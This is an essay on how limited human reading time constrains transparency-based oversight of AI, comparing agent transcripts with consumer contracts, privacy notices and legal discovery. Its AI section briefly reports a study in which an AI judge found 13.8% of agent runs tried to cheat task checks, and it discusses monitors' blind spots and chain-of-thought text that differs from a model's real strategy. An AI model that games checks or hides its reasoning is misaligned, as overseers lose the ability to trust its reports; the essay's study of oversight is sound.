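# Human reading capacity as a limit on transparency-based oversight of AI

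## Why reading capacity could limit oversight

Transparency-based oversight works by disclosing information about a system or an organisation to people who can act on it. Lenders print their terms, listed companies file annual reports, and banks notify the authorities of transfers that look suspicious. Much of the planning for AI oversight follows the same pattern. When developers release a new model, they publish a system card describing its tests, behaviour and safeguards. Some also publish risk reports, which make a case for how much danger their models pose. The models also produce written records as they work. In every case, an overseer (a consumer, a safety researcher, an auditor, a regulator) has to read the material and act on it.

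Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act rests on the same expectation. It requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and correct anomalies. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that such rules assume that reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is. Psychologists have measured reading capacity, the amount an overseer can read with understanding in the time available, and AI systems now produce far more text than that.

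### The chain from disclosure to action

Disclosure protects people when someone reads what is disclosed, understands it, and acts on it, perhaps by refusing to sign or by stopping a deployment. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) summarises a 1971 panel discussion in which the political scientist Karl Deutsch divided these steps more finely. A person who attends to something must notice it, keep track of it, interpret it, choose a response, carry out the response, and learn from the result. A failure at any step defeats the purpose of disclosure.

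Relaxing the binding constraint improves oversight, but relaxing another limit does not. Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist who led the 1971 session, gave an example of misjudging which limit is binding. A foreign office's teletypes fell behind whenever world events were lively, so it replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently no one asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could process the larger volume. If their reading was the binding constraint, the new printers only moved the backlog from the teletypes to the officials' desks.

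One way to distinguish reading capacity from the other limits is to ask whether more reading time would have changed the outcome. In patent offices, it apparently would have. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less valid.

More reading time may fail to improve oversight for several reasons. The document may omit or misstate the vital fact. The reader may lack the expertise to see what the fact means, or may understand it but have no power to stop anything. The reader may also spend the extra time on something else.

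### A day's reading, in words and tokens

Brysbaert's 2019 review, *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English non-fiction silently averaged 238 words a minute, and most fell between 175 and 300. Textbooks had long given a higher figure of 300. Much higher speeds are skimming, and beyond about 1,000 words a minute readers lose much of the meaning.

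At 238 words a minute, reading a million words takes about 70 hours. Someone who reads for six hours, which is a lot for one day, covers about 86,000 words.

AI developers measure text in tokens, the units in which a language model takes in and produces text. A token is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. A common rule of thumb is that one token equals three-quarters of an English word, so the six-hour day comes to roughly 114,000 tokens. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Brysbaert's figure is for prose, while much of what AI systems write is code, file listings and error messages. A reader can skip some of this material, but other parts take far longer to read than prose.

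AI agents produce the longest records. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes what happened, and repeats. A transcript is the full record of one run, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results.

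*Interlock* (2026) gives lengths for 32,370 runs in which two mid-sized open models from the Qwen family worked through 3,278 tasks. The average transcript held about 84,300 tokens and 42 tool calls, and one run in twenty exceeded 171,500 tokens. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set much bigger jobs, such as rebuilding a large piece of software in another programming language, and reported an average of 27.2 million tokens a run, with a maximum of 877 million. These totals count the same text many times, because the software around an agent sends the accumulated history back to the model at every step. The average therefore overstates the reading load, which it would put at about 240 days for a single run. The models themselves wrote 192.7 million tokens over 1,300 runs, or about 148,000 per run. A reader would also need some of the tool results, so the actual amount to read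 is higher than that.

| Material | Tokens | Hours at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Average run, *Interlock* | 84,300 | 4.4 |
| Run at the 95th percentile, *Interlock* | 171,500 | 9.0 |
| Model-written text of an average run, Desai and colleagues | 148,000 | 7.8 |
| Model-written text of all 1,300 runs, Desai and colleagues | 192.7 million | 10,100 |
| All 32,370 runs, *Interlock* | 2.7 billion | 143,000 |

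A person could therefore read the transcript of a single run. The agents in *SWE-Marathon* had between two and ten hours for each task, so a person reading along could just about keep up with one agent, though doing so would remove most of the reason for using the agent. The difficulty is the number of runs. The *Interlock* transcripts, a by-product of one research project, would take one person more than a century to read at six hours a day and 220 working days a year.

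### What information consumes

Simon's 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) excerpts at length, gives the standard argument for why limited reading capacity matters. Just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, Simon argued, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Most of the cost of information therefore falls on its recipients. When Simon suggested that friends work out what a newspaper cost them, including the time spent reading it, the answer usually alarmed them.

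Simon drew from this the design rule that a new office or computer between the source and the reader saves attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A summary that people read in addition to the original increases the demand on their attention.

Economists later built a formal theory on this idea, following work by Christopher Sims in 2003. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review it. In these models a person must choose an action without knowing the true state of the world. Any information about that state is available, but taking it in is costly. The person decides what to learn, and how precisely, so as to maximise

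expected payoff − λ × information processed

where "information processed" means the average reduction in the person's uncertainty, and λ is the price of a unit of attention. The addition to Simon is a set of predictions about *what* goes unread. People attend more closely when the stakes are high for them, when they are unsure beforehand, and when information is cheap to absorb. When attention costs enough, or they already feel sure enough, they may not look at all and simply do the same thing every time. The models also explain why people prepare too little for rare disasters.

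Suppose an overseer approves agent runs that each take 4.4 hours to read, that one run in a thousand goes badly wrong, and that reading always reveals it. Finding one bad run then takes about 4,400 hours. An overseer who approves everything unread is right 999 times in a thousand, and reading is worthwhile to the overseer only if they value preventing the harm more than two or three years of full-time work. They may well not if the harm falls on other people. An overseer in this position might leave extra reading time unused, and a larger personal stake in the result might improve oversight more than extra time would.

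### Three claims about too much disclosure

Critics of disclosure tend to run three claims together, and the evidence and the remedy differ for each.

Disclosed material protects nobody if nobody reads it. This is close to true by definition, since people can't act on information they haven't read. Length doesn't matter, so even a one-page notice fails if no one opens it. However, a discloser may behave better just because they think someone might read the material. A record that nobody reads today can also help an investigator after something has gone wrong, which is a good reason to keep transcripts even when no one has time for them now.

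A stronger claim is that extra material makes the rest less useful, so disclosing more can leave overseers worse off. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), an economics paper, models this effect using the reports that American banks file on transfers they suspect of being money laundering. The authorities fine a bank for failing to report a transfer that later proves to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

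In the model, the bank examines a transfer and receives a high or low signal that is correct with a known probability. It then files a report or stays silent. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and chooses how hard to investigate. If it prosecutes a transfer that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The numbers in this example are invented but follow the model's formulas. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transfers are laundering and that a signal is right 90% of the time. The high signal appears on 9 of the 10 criminal transfers and 99 of the 990 honest ones, 108 in all. If the bank reports exactly those, a report raises the chance that a transfer is criminal from 1% to 8.3%, and the absence of a report lowers it to about 0.1%. The government's best level of effort on a transfer rises in proportion to that chance. Suppose it would investigate one transfer in ten without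 any information from the bank. With these reports, it investigates about 83% of the reported transfers and 1% of the rest, roughly 100 in total, and catches seven or eight of the ten launderers.

If the fine is high enough, the bank will report even transfers with a low signal. When it stays silent about such a transfer, it is fined only if the transfer is criminal and the government happens to investigate it, which has a probability of about one in 80,000. If filing a report costs the bank $50, silence is therefore cheaper while the fine is below roughly $4 million. Above that, the bank does better to report every transfer. The government then has 1,000 reports that it cannot tell apart, so it spreads the same 100 investigations evenly across them and catches one launderer in ten, the same as it would with no reports at all.

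Takáts proves more generally that as fines go up, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to the level they would be at if banks reported nothing. The remedies are lower fines or a fee for each report, which makes the bank pay for some of the work its report creates for the reader.

The evidence from banking is mixed. In the United States, fines and reports climbed steeply from the late 1990s, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, as the model predicts. But these are national totals, and much else changed over the period, including the work of investigators after September 2001. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones.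 Pressure on disclosers can evidently produce more useful material as well as more padding.

The model may also fit AI less well because its extreme result depends on the report being crude. The bank knows whether the signal was high or low but cannot pass that on, so when it reports everything, the information is lost and no amount of reading can recover it. A transcript still contains the detail. A reader with enough time, or a good enough search tool, could still find one alarming transcript among a thousand dull ones. Dilution is therefore mostly a reading-capacity problem for transcripts, though it can cause a true loss of information when the reports are bare alerts or one-line risk ratings.

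The last claim is that a discloser can bury important information on purpose. Martin Shubik, an economist on the same 1971 panel as Simon, remarked that it is easy to swindle unwary stockholders by supplying financial details and footnotes they do not understand. Such a swindler wants readers to be confused, unlike Takáts's bank, which floods the government with information out of fear and gains nothing from the confusion. More reading time may help against a swindler, but only up to a point, because whoever controls the volume can add pages more easily than the reader can add hours. Showing that someone buried information on purpose also requires evidence of motive, and a document's length alone does not provide it.

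### Rival views

Many people who have thought about disclosure doubt that reading capacity is the main problem. One argument is that a few expert readers suffice, which is reasonable when many people depend on one text. Most shareholders never open an annual report, but if one competent analyst finds a problem in the accounts, everyone can learn of it. Even a 100,000-word document takes only about seven hours to read. The argument is much weaker for transcripts, because each one records a different event, and reading one carefully reveals little about the next. Experts can read a random sample to estimate how common a fault is, but if they read 1% of the runs, they have a 1% chance of seeing any particular run, so sampling protects poorly against a rare disaster.

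A common response to this limit is to use a monitor, an AI model or program that reads transcripts and flags those that look concerning. Desai and colleagues used an AI judge to help analyse all 1,300 of their transcripts. The judge found that 13.8% of the runs contained at least one action that looked like an attempt to cheat the task's checks. By Simon's rule this is a saving, because a person now has about 180 runs to read instead of 1,300. Those 180 would still take around 1,400 hours to read if they were of average length.

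Naito objects to machine reading because a checker that works by probabilities must itself be checked, and a person who relies on its verdict to approve something has certified what no one reviewed. Reid and colleagues add that an AI judge may make the same errors as the system it judges. Desai and colleagues concede that they have not measured how many cheats their audit missed. But human reviewers also err with some probability, and testing a monitor on a sample takes far less reading than doing its whole job. These objections seem to be more a reason to measure how much monitors miss than a reason to reject machine reading. Naito's argument does not apply where a program can prove an answer correct, as with some mathematics. For everything else, Naito would rather limit how much people may submit for review.

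Hiring more readers is the most obvious remedy, but Naito's arithmetic suggests it would work only temporarily. Review is possible only while the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs stays within the hours available. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff would keep review possible for 2.6 more years.

Other critics think the main limit on oversight is something other than reading capacity. One candidate is the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought, the text many models produce while working towards an answer. Reid and colleagues note that this text can differ from the strategy the model actually acts on. If the text omits the decisive fact, spending more time reading it will not reveal that fact.

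A shortage of expertise can also limit oversight. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) agrees that the human capacity to verify AI work is a key constraint, but attributes the cost of verification to scarce specialists and slow feedback. The cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of checking it rises, so firms deploy the work unchecked. Extra reading time would help little if the readers could not judge the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) puts more of the blame on design. People who use agents have to pursue their own goals while also granting permissions, checking accuracy and foreseeing consequences, and the tools present the system's processing in the system's terms rather than the user's. On this view, a better display could help an overseer do more in the same amount of time.

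Oversight also requires acting on a problem once it is known. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. The study is at best suggestive about human overseers, because it covers only failures, an AI model did the annotating, and the agents that missed or ignored the evidence were also AI. It does show that a warning can be recorded, and even put in front of a reader, without leading to action. The researchers also excluded seven transcripts of more than 200,000 characters, on the grounds that neither a human nor a model reads that much in one pass.

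## Consumer contracts and privacy notices

Consumer law has relied on transparency-based oversight for decades. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 made American lenders state their interest rates and fees, and lawmakers have since put similar duties on doctors, landlords, pawnshops and dog breeders. In each case the customer is the overseer, and has to read the notice and refuse a bad deal.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) that this approach chronically fails and that no redesign will fix it. They attribute the failure to the lawmakers who write the rules and the businesses that follow them, as well as to the customers who don't read the disclosures.

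### Why notices multiply and grow

A lawmaker who answers a scandal with a disclosure rule appears to have acted, spends almost no public money and meets little resistance, because businesses would rather disclose than face stricter regulation. Lawmakers add required disclosures after each new scandal and rarely remove any, since they can always imagine a customer whom one more fact would help. Asking people what they want to know doesn't shorten the list. In one large study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, 76% of patients wanted to hear about every adverse effect of a treatment, however rare. Yet when a Minnesota institute gave consumers a 16-page report card comparing 38 health plans on 20 measures, they found it cumbersome.

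Businesses then tend to disclose more than they need to. A doctor, for example, has to mention whatever a reasonable patient would find significant, which is a vague standard. Aspirin's listed side effects include hepatitis, intestinal bleeding and more than twenty others, and a doctor who fears a lawsuit is safest reciting all of them. Takáts's bank has a similar incentive when it reports every transfer to avoid a fine. But fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider also say that patients rarely sue over missing information alone and that the damages are modest.

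Readers face two problems, overload and accumulation. Overload occurs when a single notice is too long or too dense to absorb. Police warnings to American suspects about their rights average 96 words, but a psychologist whom Ben-Shahar and Schneider quote says people can take in fewer than 75 words of such a warning. Accumulation occurs when each notice might be manageable but there are too many of them. In The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe how the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a clear mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests. At a real closing, the borrower receives it along with about fifty other forms, often totaling more than a hundred pages, and no single agency has the authority to reduce the paperwork.

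Attention has been compared to a common pasture, because each lawmaker draws on it without considering how much the others use. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, draws the strongest conclusion from this, that people could not attend to more than a few of the notices they meet even if they wanted to. The book of the same title follows an imaginary person who reads them all. As Bubb retells it in *TMI?*, the person starts the day by pausing the morning news to read the small print in a commercial, and breakfast is a slog.

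Some mandated notices would not adequately inform even a reader with unlimited time. About 6,600 American colleges must publish crime statistics so that students and parents can judge how safe a campus is, but the statistics don't reliably show which of two colleges is safer. Colleges must count an aggravated assault once for each victim but a robbery once for each incident. They also report totals instead of rates, which makes a large campus look more dangerous than a small one with the same crime rate. An expert who audits these reports told a journalist that no campus had ever fully complied with the rules.

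Much of the text people scroll past isn't required by law. A critic replying to the book in The Regulatory Review points out that private lawyers put many of the terms in Apple's iTunes agreement to protect the company, so repealing disclosure laws wouldn't remove them. This matters for the argument about lawmakers, but less for customers, who have the same amount to read either way.

### How long it would take to read everything

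In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long an American would need to read, once a year, the privacy policy of every website he or she visited. The median policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Using audience figures, they estimated that the average person visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading all of their policies would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online.

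The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate. McDonald and Cranor had only weekly and monthly figures, so they multiplied the monthly count by twelve and subtracted roughly 30% for return visits. If people return to the same sites more than that, the total is lower. They found one small study in which 25 people visited an average of 390 sites over about 105 days, so a figure above a thousand a year is at least plausible.

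The reading-speed estimate of ten minutes per policy is probably too low. McDonald and Cranor also gave 212 people one of six policies and asked five simple multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether the company could add them to a marketing list. For policies of typical length, the median time to answer was 23 or 24 minutes, more than twice the estimate for reading the whole text. Finding the company's street address took about six minutes. At that rate, a person would need 154 hours a year to skim every policy.

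Cranor, who studies privacy policies, told Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, that even she does not spend 244 hours a year reading them, so we should not expect anyone to read them all. But that total is weak evidence about whether people can read any particular notice. Someone with ten minutes to spare could read the policy of the one company that worried them. If reading capacity were the only obstacle, people would presumably read a few important documents and skip the rest.

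### Who opens the contract

Consumers mostly don't read software licence agreements. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) studied a panel of American households that had let a research company log every web page they opened. In January 2007, 45,091 of these households visited at least one of 66 software companies that posted their licences publicly online. The researchers counted a licence as "read" if a visitor kept it open for at least one second.

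By that generous standard, people read the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software companies' websites, or about one in 2,200. Many of these visitors were surely not shopping, but of the 3,534 people who reached a checkout page during the month, only six had opened the licence. The licences averaged 2,277 words, which would take eight to ten minutes to read, but the median time on the page in the 55 visits was 29 seconds, enough for perhaps 115 words. In the final version of the study, which covered 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) again found one or two readers per thousand shoppers.

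In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011), Marotta-Wurgler tested whether more people read licences that are easier to find. The study compared companies that left the licence behind a link with companies that made customers click "I agree" next to it. Across 81 retailers, the more prominent arrangement raised readership by about 0.36 percentage points, from a base of 1% or less. The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers, had just recommended "I agree" boxes in the hope that more people would read the terms.

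In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Participants could skip the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join, and 74% did. Everyone then saw the terms of service without having to look for them. Reading the terms would have taken 15 to 17 minutes, but participants spent 51 seconds on average, and the median in the researchers' later account was 14 seconds. One clause allowed users' data to be shared with the National Security Agency and employers, and another gave the company each user's first-born child as payment. Of the participants, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed the clauses. According to Sovern, a law professor who wrote about the study, the participants were undergraduates in a communications class, and the first-born clause remained in force until 2050 for those with no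 children yet.

In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, an age group that professes more concern about privacy. They changed the payment to a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83.4% of participants accepted. Another clause, in the privacy policy, let NameDrop switch on users' cameras and microphones without notice. 77.6% of participants skipped the policy, and 91.4% accepted it.

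These results probably exaggerate the danger. The participants believed they were helping to evaluate a website, so they had little reason to be careful, and no court would enforce a clause demanding a child or a kidney. Someone who had read the clause might have taken it as a joke and agreed anyway. The time spent on the page is better evidence than the rate of agreement, because 14 seconds isn't long enough to find the clause.

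*The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* describes how the software firm PC Pitstop hid an offer of possible financial compensation in its licence, for customers who read that section and got in touch. Four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000 prize. A few minutes of reading would have earned a customer the money, but customers decide whether to read a licence based on what they expect to find in it, and they don't expect a cash prize.

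### Whether a few readers can protect everyone

In 1979 the law professor Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde argued that a minority of careful shoppers can protect those who don't read the contract. If a seller can't tell who has read it, it must offer everyone the same terms. Harsh terms drive readers away, and if there are enough readers, the lost sales cost the seller more than the harsh terms save. Lawyers who oppose regulating contracts have relied on this argument ever since, and judges have used similar reasoning about competition to enforce fine print.

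Far more people need to read a licence than a company's accounts for their reading to keep the business in check. A shopper who dislikes a licence usually closes the page without telling anyone, and the seller notices only if many others do the same.

Bakos and colleagues worked out how many. In the simplest version of their calculation, readers buy as often as anyone else when the terms are fair and never buy when they are harsh. The seller then does better with fair terms if

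share of buyers who read ≥ extra cost of fair terms ÷ (price − cost of supplying the product on harsh terms)

Suppose a seller charges $50 for a program that costs almost nothing to copy, and a fair contract would include a year of technical support, which costs the seller $10 per customer. With 1,000 customers, leaving out the support saves $10,000. The seller loses $50 for each customer who reads the contract and walks away, so 200 customers, a fifth of the total, would have to do so to cancel the saving. The actual number of readers is one or two, so the seller would lose only $50 or $100.

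The $10 in this example follows the researchers' estimate that such support costs about 20% of a product's price. They based this on what software companies charge for support, which is a rough guide to what it costs them. The gap is around 200-fold, so the imprecision hardly matters for expensive terms, but it does for very cheap ones. If a fairer clause cost the seller less than about 0.1% of the price, or five cents on a $50 program, even this tiny minority could be worth pleasing.

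The researchers also checked whether shoppers learn about bad licences from other people who have read them, by looking at visits to 25 popular websites that review products or expose unfair practices. In 148,552 browsing sessions, they found three people who had looked at anything about licence terms.

Still, sellers don't seem to exploit their customers' inattention as fully as they could. Marotta-Wurgler's earlier analysis of 647 software licences found that nearly all were harsher than the law's default rules, but not all were as harsh as the law allows. If readers aren't restraining sellers, concern for their reputation or the threat of litigation may be. A company may also keep harsh terms on paper and relax them for customers who complain. Bakos and colleagues could not test any of these explanations. They can rule out the informed minority only for software sold online in 2007, though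 that market was a favourable place to find one, since comparing rival products took just a few clicks.

### Shorter notices

Simplification is the obvious remedy for overload, and there is some reason to expect it to help. People may spend about as long on a short notice as on a long one, so a shorter text would let them read a larger share of what matters. In a 2013 experiment by Nili Steinfeld, which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, participants shown a 451-word privacy statement looked at it for close to a minute. People spent 51 seconds on NameDrop's terms, which were about nine times longer. The studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but a minute is enough to read about half of the 451-word statement and only around 5% of NameDrop's terms.

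Understanding more is useful only if it changes what people do. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, a 2016 paper by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, reports an experiment in which people online were asked for intimate information about their sexual behaviour and shown different privacy notices. Some notices followed the accepted advice on clear drafting, and others used a brief warning label to highlight the worrying practices. The simpler notices made little or no difference to what people understood about the use of their information or to how much they were willing to reveal. A warning label takes seconds to read, so lack of time is unlikely to explain this result. People may have trusted the researchers, or may have learned from years of useless notices to ignore even the good ones.

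Simplifying can also make an accurate disclosure misleading. European guidelines let drug leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of users. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite research in which patients took the word to mean about 45%, and doctors about 25%.

Improving individual forms also doesn't reduce the number of forms people have to read. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's mortgage form may be excellent, but a borrower with fifty forms still has 49 others to read. Even if every form were half as long, the borrower would still have fifty pages to read at closing.

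### Ratings that changed behaviour

Critics of Ben-Shahar and Schneider rightly reject the charge that disclosure always fails, and most of their counterexamples are short ratings. Restaurants in Los Angeles County, for example, display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. A critic in The Regulatory Review reports that the distribution of inspection results shifted massively after most of the county's cities made display compulsory.

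A restaurant inspection grade takes almost no reading capacity, because a trained inspector has already assessed the restaurant. Customers also see it at the door, when they can still easily choose to eat somewhere else. The public policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil generalised from cases like this in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They argued that disclosure succeeds when the information fits into the way people already make decisions, and when the rated organisations notice and respond to what those people do.

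Whether disclosure is mandatory also seems to matter. Maricopa County in Arizona let each restaurant decide in 2011 whether to post its grade, and restaurants agreed after only 57.6% of inspections. Customers could infer very little from a missing grade, because 48% of the restaurants that declined had earned an A. Violations fell only slightly.

Some of the critics' other examples did not depend on consumers. The same critic in The Regulatory Review describes American water utilities, which had to start telling customers about contaminants. Customers can hardly switch to another supply, but large utilities cut their total violations by 30% to 44% and their severe health violations by 40% to 57%. Death rates fell at poorly rated dialysis clinics after Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, published ratings, although patients did not switch clinics. Managers may have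 feared embarrassment or learned from measuring their performance for the first time.

The dialysis result needs some caution because a clinic that scores badly in one year has often been unlucky as well as bad, so its death rate would probably improve somewhat the next year even without a rating. Ratings can also improve because businesses, or their inspectors, learn to produce good ones. Ben-Shahar and Schneider make this complaint about San Diego, where nearly all restaurants got an A. The critic replies that better kitchens would produce the same pattern, so the distribution of grades alone can't show who is right.

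Contracts are harder to grade than restaurant kitchens because people want different things from them. Almost every diner wants fewer germs, but a ban on transferring a software licence matters only to buyers who plan to resell it. Even for health care, where everyone wants to survive, decades of research have not produced a reliable score, partly because the best doctors attract the riskiest patients.

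It also matters who issues the rating. In the late 1990s the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, put its hopes in privacy seals, badges that websites could display after a private organisation had certified their policies. McDonald and Cranor mention a study of the best-known seal, TRUSTe, which found that sites with the seal typically had less protective privacy policies than sites without it. A seal takes almost no time to read, but customers who relied on this one to choose sites would on average have ended up with less privacy protection than if they had ignored it.

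### Software that reads for the consumer

Another way around the limits of human reading capacity is to have software read the documents. Under the Platform for Privacy Preferences, an early web standard, companies wrote their privacy policies in a coded form that a browser could compare with the user's preferences. Popular browsers supported it, but according to McDonald and Cranor most users never became familiar with it. Another program, EULAlyzer, scanned licences for worrying language. Of the three people Bakos and colleagues observed looking up information about licence terms, two were downloading EULAlyzer.

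Modern language models can summarise an ordinary contract without cooperation from the company that wrote it, which removes one of the old obstacles. The obstacle that Ben-Shahar and Chilton found remains, because a summary is another short notice, and the customer still has to care about it and have a better alternative.

An assistant that shopped on the customer's behalf might do more. The informed-minority calculation requires only that enough buyers leave when the terms are bad, whether or not a human reads them. If a fifth of customers used assistants that refused harsh licences, the seller in the $50 example would have to offer fair ones, and even customers with no assistant would benefit. This would work only if people told their assistants to give up a product they wanted because of a clause that would probably never affect them. It would also fail if sellers could recognise the assistants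 and show them better contracts than other customers see, since the argument depends on sellers not knowing who reads the terms.

### Whether reading would pay

The clickstream researchers have explained their results in two ways. Bakos and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the limiting factor was the effort of reading and understanding licences, since accessing them took almost none. Marotta-Wurgler, one of those colleagues, had written in 2011 that the issue was how much people expected to benefit from reading. Counting how many people open a licence can't show which explanation is right, because a sensible shopper would skip a licence that wasn't worth the effort, whether the effort was too high or the expected benefit too low.

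Prices help a little. McDonald and Cranor valued an hour of leisure at $4.48, a quarter of the average wage at the time. On that basis a nine-minute licence costs a shopper about 70 cents to read. The main products of the companies in the 2009 study had a median price of $64. Nearly everyone therefore declined to spend about 1% of the price on finding out what they were agreeing to. Valuing the time at the full wage raises the cost to less than $3. If ordinary shoppers were weighing costs and benefits at all, they must have thought the benefit was very small. (The calculation leaves out the effort of making sense of legal language, which for some readers would be the larger cost.)

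The pattern of who reads supports the same conclusion. Shoppers opened licences more often when the company was small or the product was free and slightly suspicious, when a nasty surprise is more likely. Older and richer shoppers also read more. The researchers suggest that these shoppers found reading easier, so the effort of reading probably plays some part. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch likewise found that people who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read terms of service, though that feeling may partly be an excuse for skipping terms that looked pointless anyway.

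The most direct way to test whether reading changes people's decisions is to look at those who did read. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that shoppers who read the licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided it was. The finding is weakened by the clickstream studies' definition of reading as one second on the page, since many of the "readers" can't have known how one-sided the licence was. In Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's data, by contrast, the few students who rejected NameDrop's terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed. Reading may have put them off, or wary people may read more.

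The expected benefit of reading is low because customers can't negotiate a standard contract, and most of its clauses concern events that will probably never happen to them. Another critic in The Regulatory Review adds that a firm that sells the same product thousands of times can afford to have lawyers polish each clause, while a customer who makes many small purchases could never justify studying all the contracts. On this view, disclosure mainly protects firms legally, since a customer who clicks "I agree" has formally accepted the terms, and this would be true even if customers had more time to read.

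The contracts and notices people accept add up to more than they can read, but reading capacity is probably not the main obstacle with most individual contracts. Few people would spend an extra hour a day reading software licences, and most of those who did would buy the software anyway. Extra time might matter more for a mortgage, where the sums are large and the borrower can sometimes still withdraw. For ordinary purchases, limiting what a contract can do may be more effective. Idaho, North Carolina and Montana, for example, refuse to enforce clauses that dictate where a consumer must sue, which protects customers who have never opened the contract.

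## Document review in lawsuits

Lawyers in a large lawsuit have a motive to read that most software buyers lack, and they often have the money to pay for the reading. In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other through a process called discovery. The side that holds the files searches them and hands over those that fall within the request, called responsive documents, but it may withhold privileged material, such as confidential legal advice. The requesting side, which is the overseer here, then looks through what it receives for the few documents that could decide the case.

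Either search can be enormous. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) discusses the papers of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, which run to 1.4 million documents. Bloomberg Law's *Under Fire* puts document review at 50 to 90 percent of discovery costs.

A party can't lawfully withhold a damaging memo, but can deliver it among a hundred thousand dull ones and leave the opponent to pay for the reading. American procedure offers some protection. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer must certify that a response has no improper purpose, such as needlessly raising costs. Rule 34 requires parties to produce documents as they ordinarily keep them, or to sort and label them to match the request. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) cites a 2010 case in which a company produced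 over 30% too much, and the judge counted this towards finding that it had lost its right to keep privileged documents secret. Padding can therefore bring a penalty, somewhat like the fee per report that Takáts proposed for banks. However, Rule 37 treats an incomplete response as a failure to respond, so even a lawyer with nothing to hide may hand over too much.

### What the searchers could not see

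*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested how well lawyers could search about 40,000 documents, or 350,000 pages, assembled to defend a corporate lawsuit. They used an IBM system that retrieved documents containing chosen words. The two lead defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers marked the retrieved documents and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they had over 75% of the relevant documents, the share they considered essential.

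Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant. Precision averaged 79% and recall 20% over the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored. The 20% is a maximum because they looked for missed documents by sampling the parts of the file most likely to contain them, and there may have been more elsewhere.

Suppose 500 of the 40,000 documents are relevant to a request. A search with those averages returns about 127 documents, of which 100 are relevant. The lawyer reads the 127, finds nearly four in five useful, and reasonably concludes that the search is going well. The other 400 relevant documents are among the 39,873 that nobody has opened, about one in every hundred. The lawyer can judge precision by reading the results, but judging recall requires knowing how many relevant documents the search missed. In a later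 experiment that Grossman and Cormack cite, most searchers thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents when average recall was 7%.

The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. People who wrote critically about the accident behind the lawsuit called it an accident, while those who might be to blame called it an "unfortunate situation". A device known as "trap correction" also appeared in documents as the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing the device's different names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

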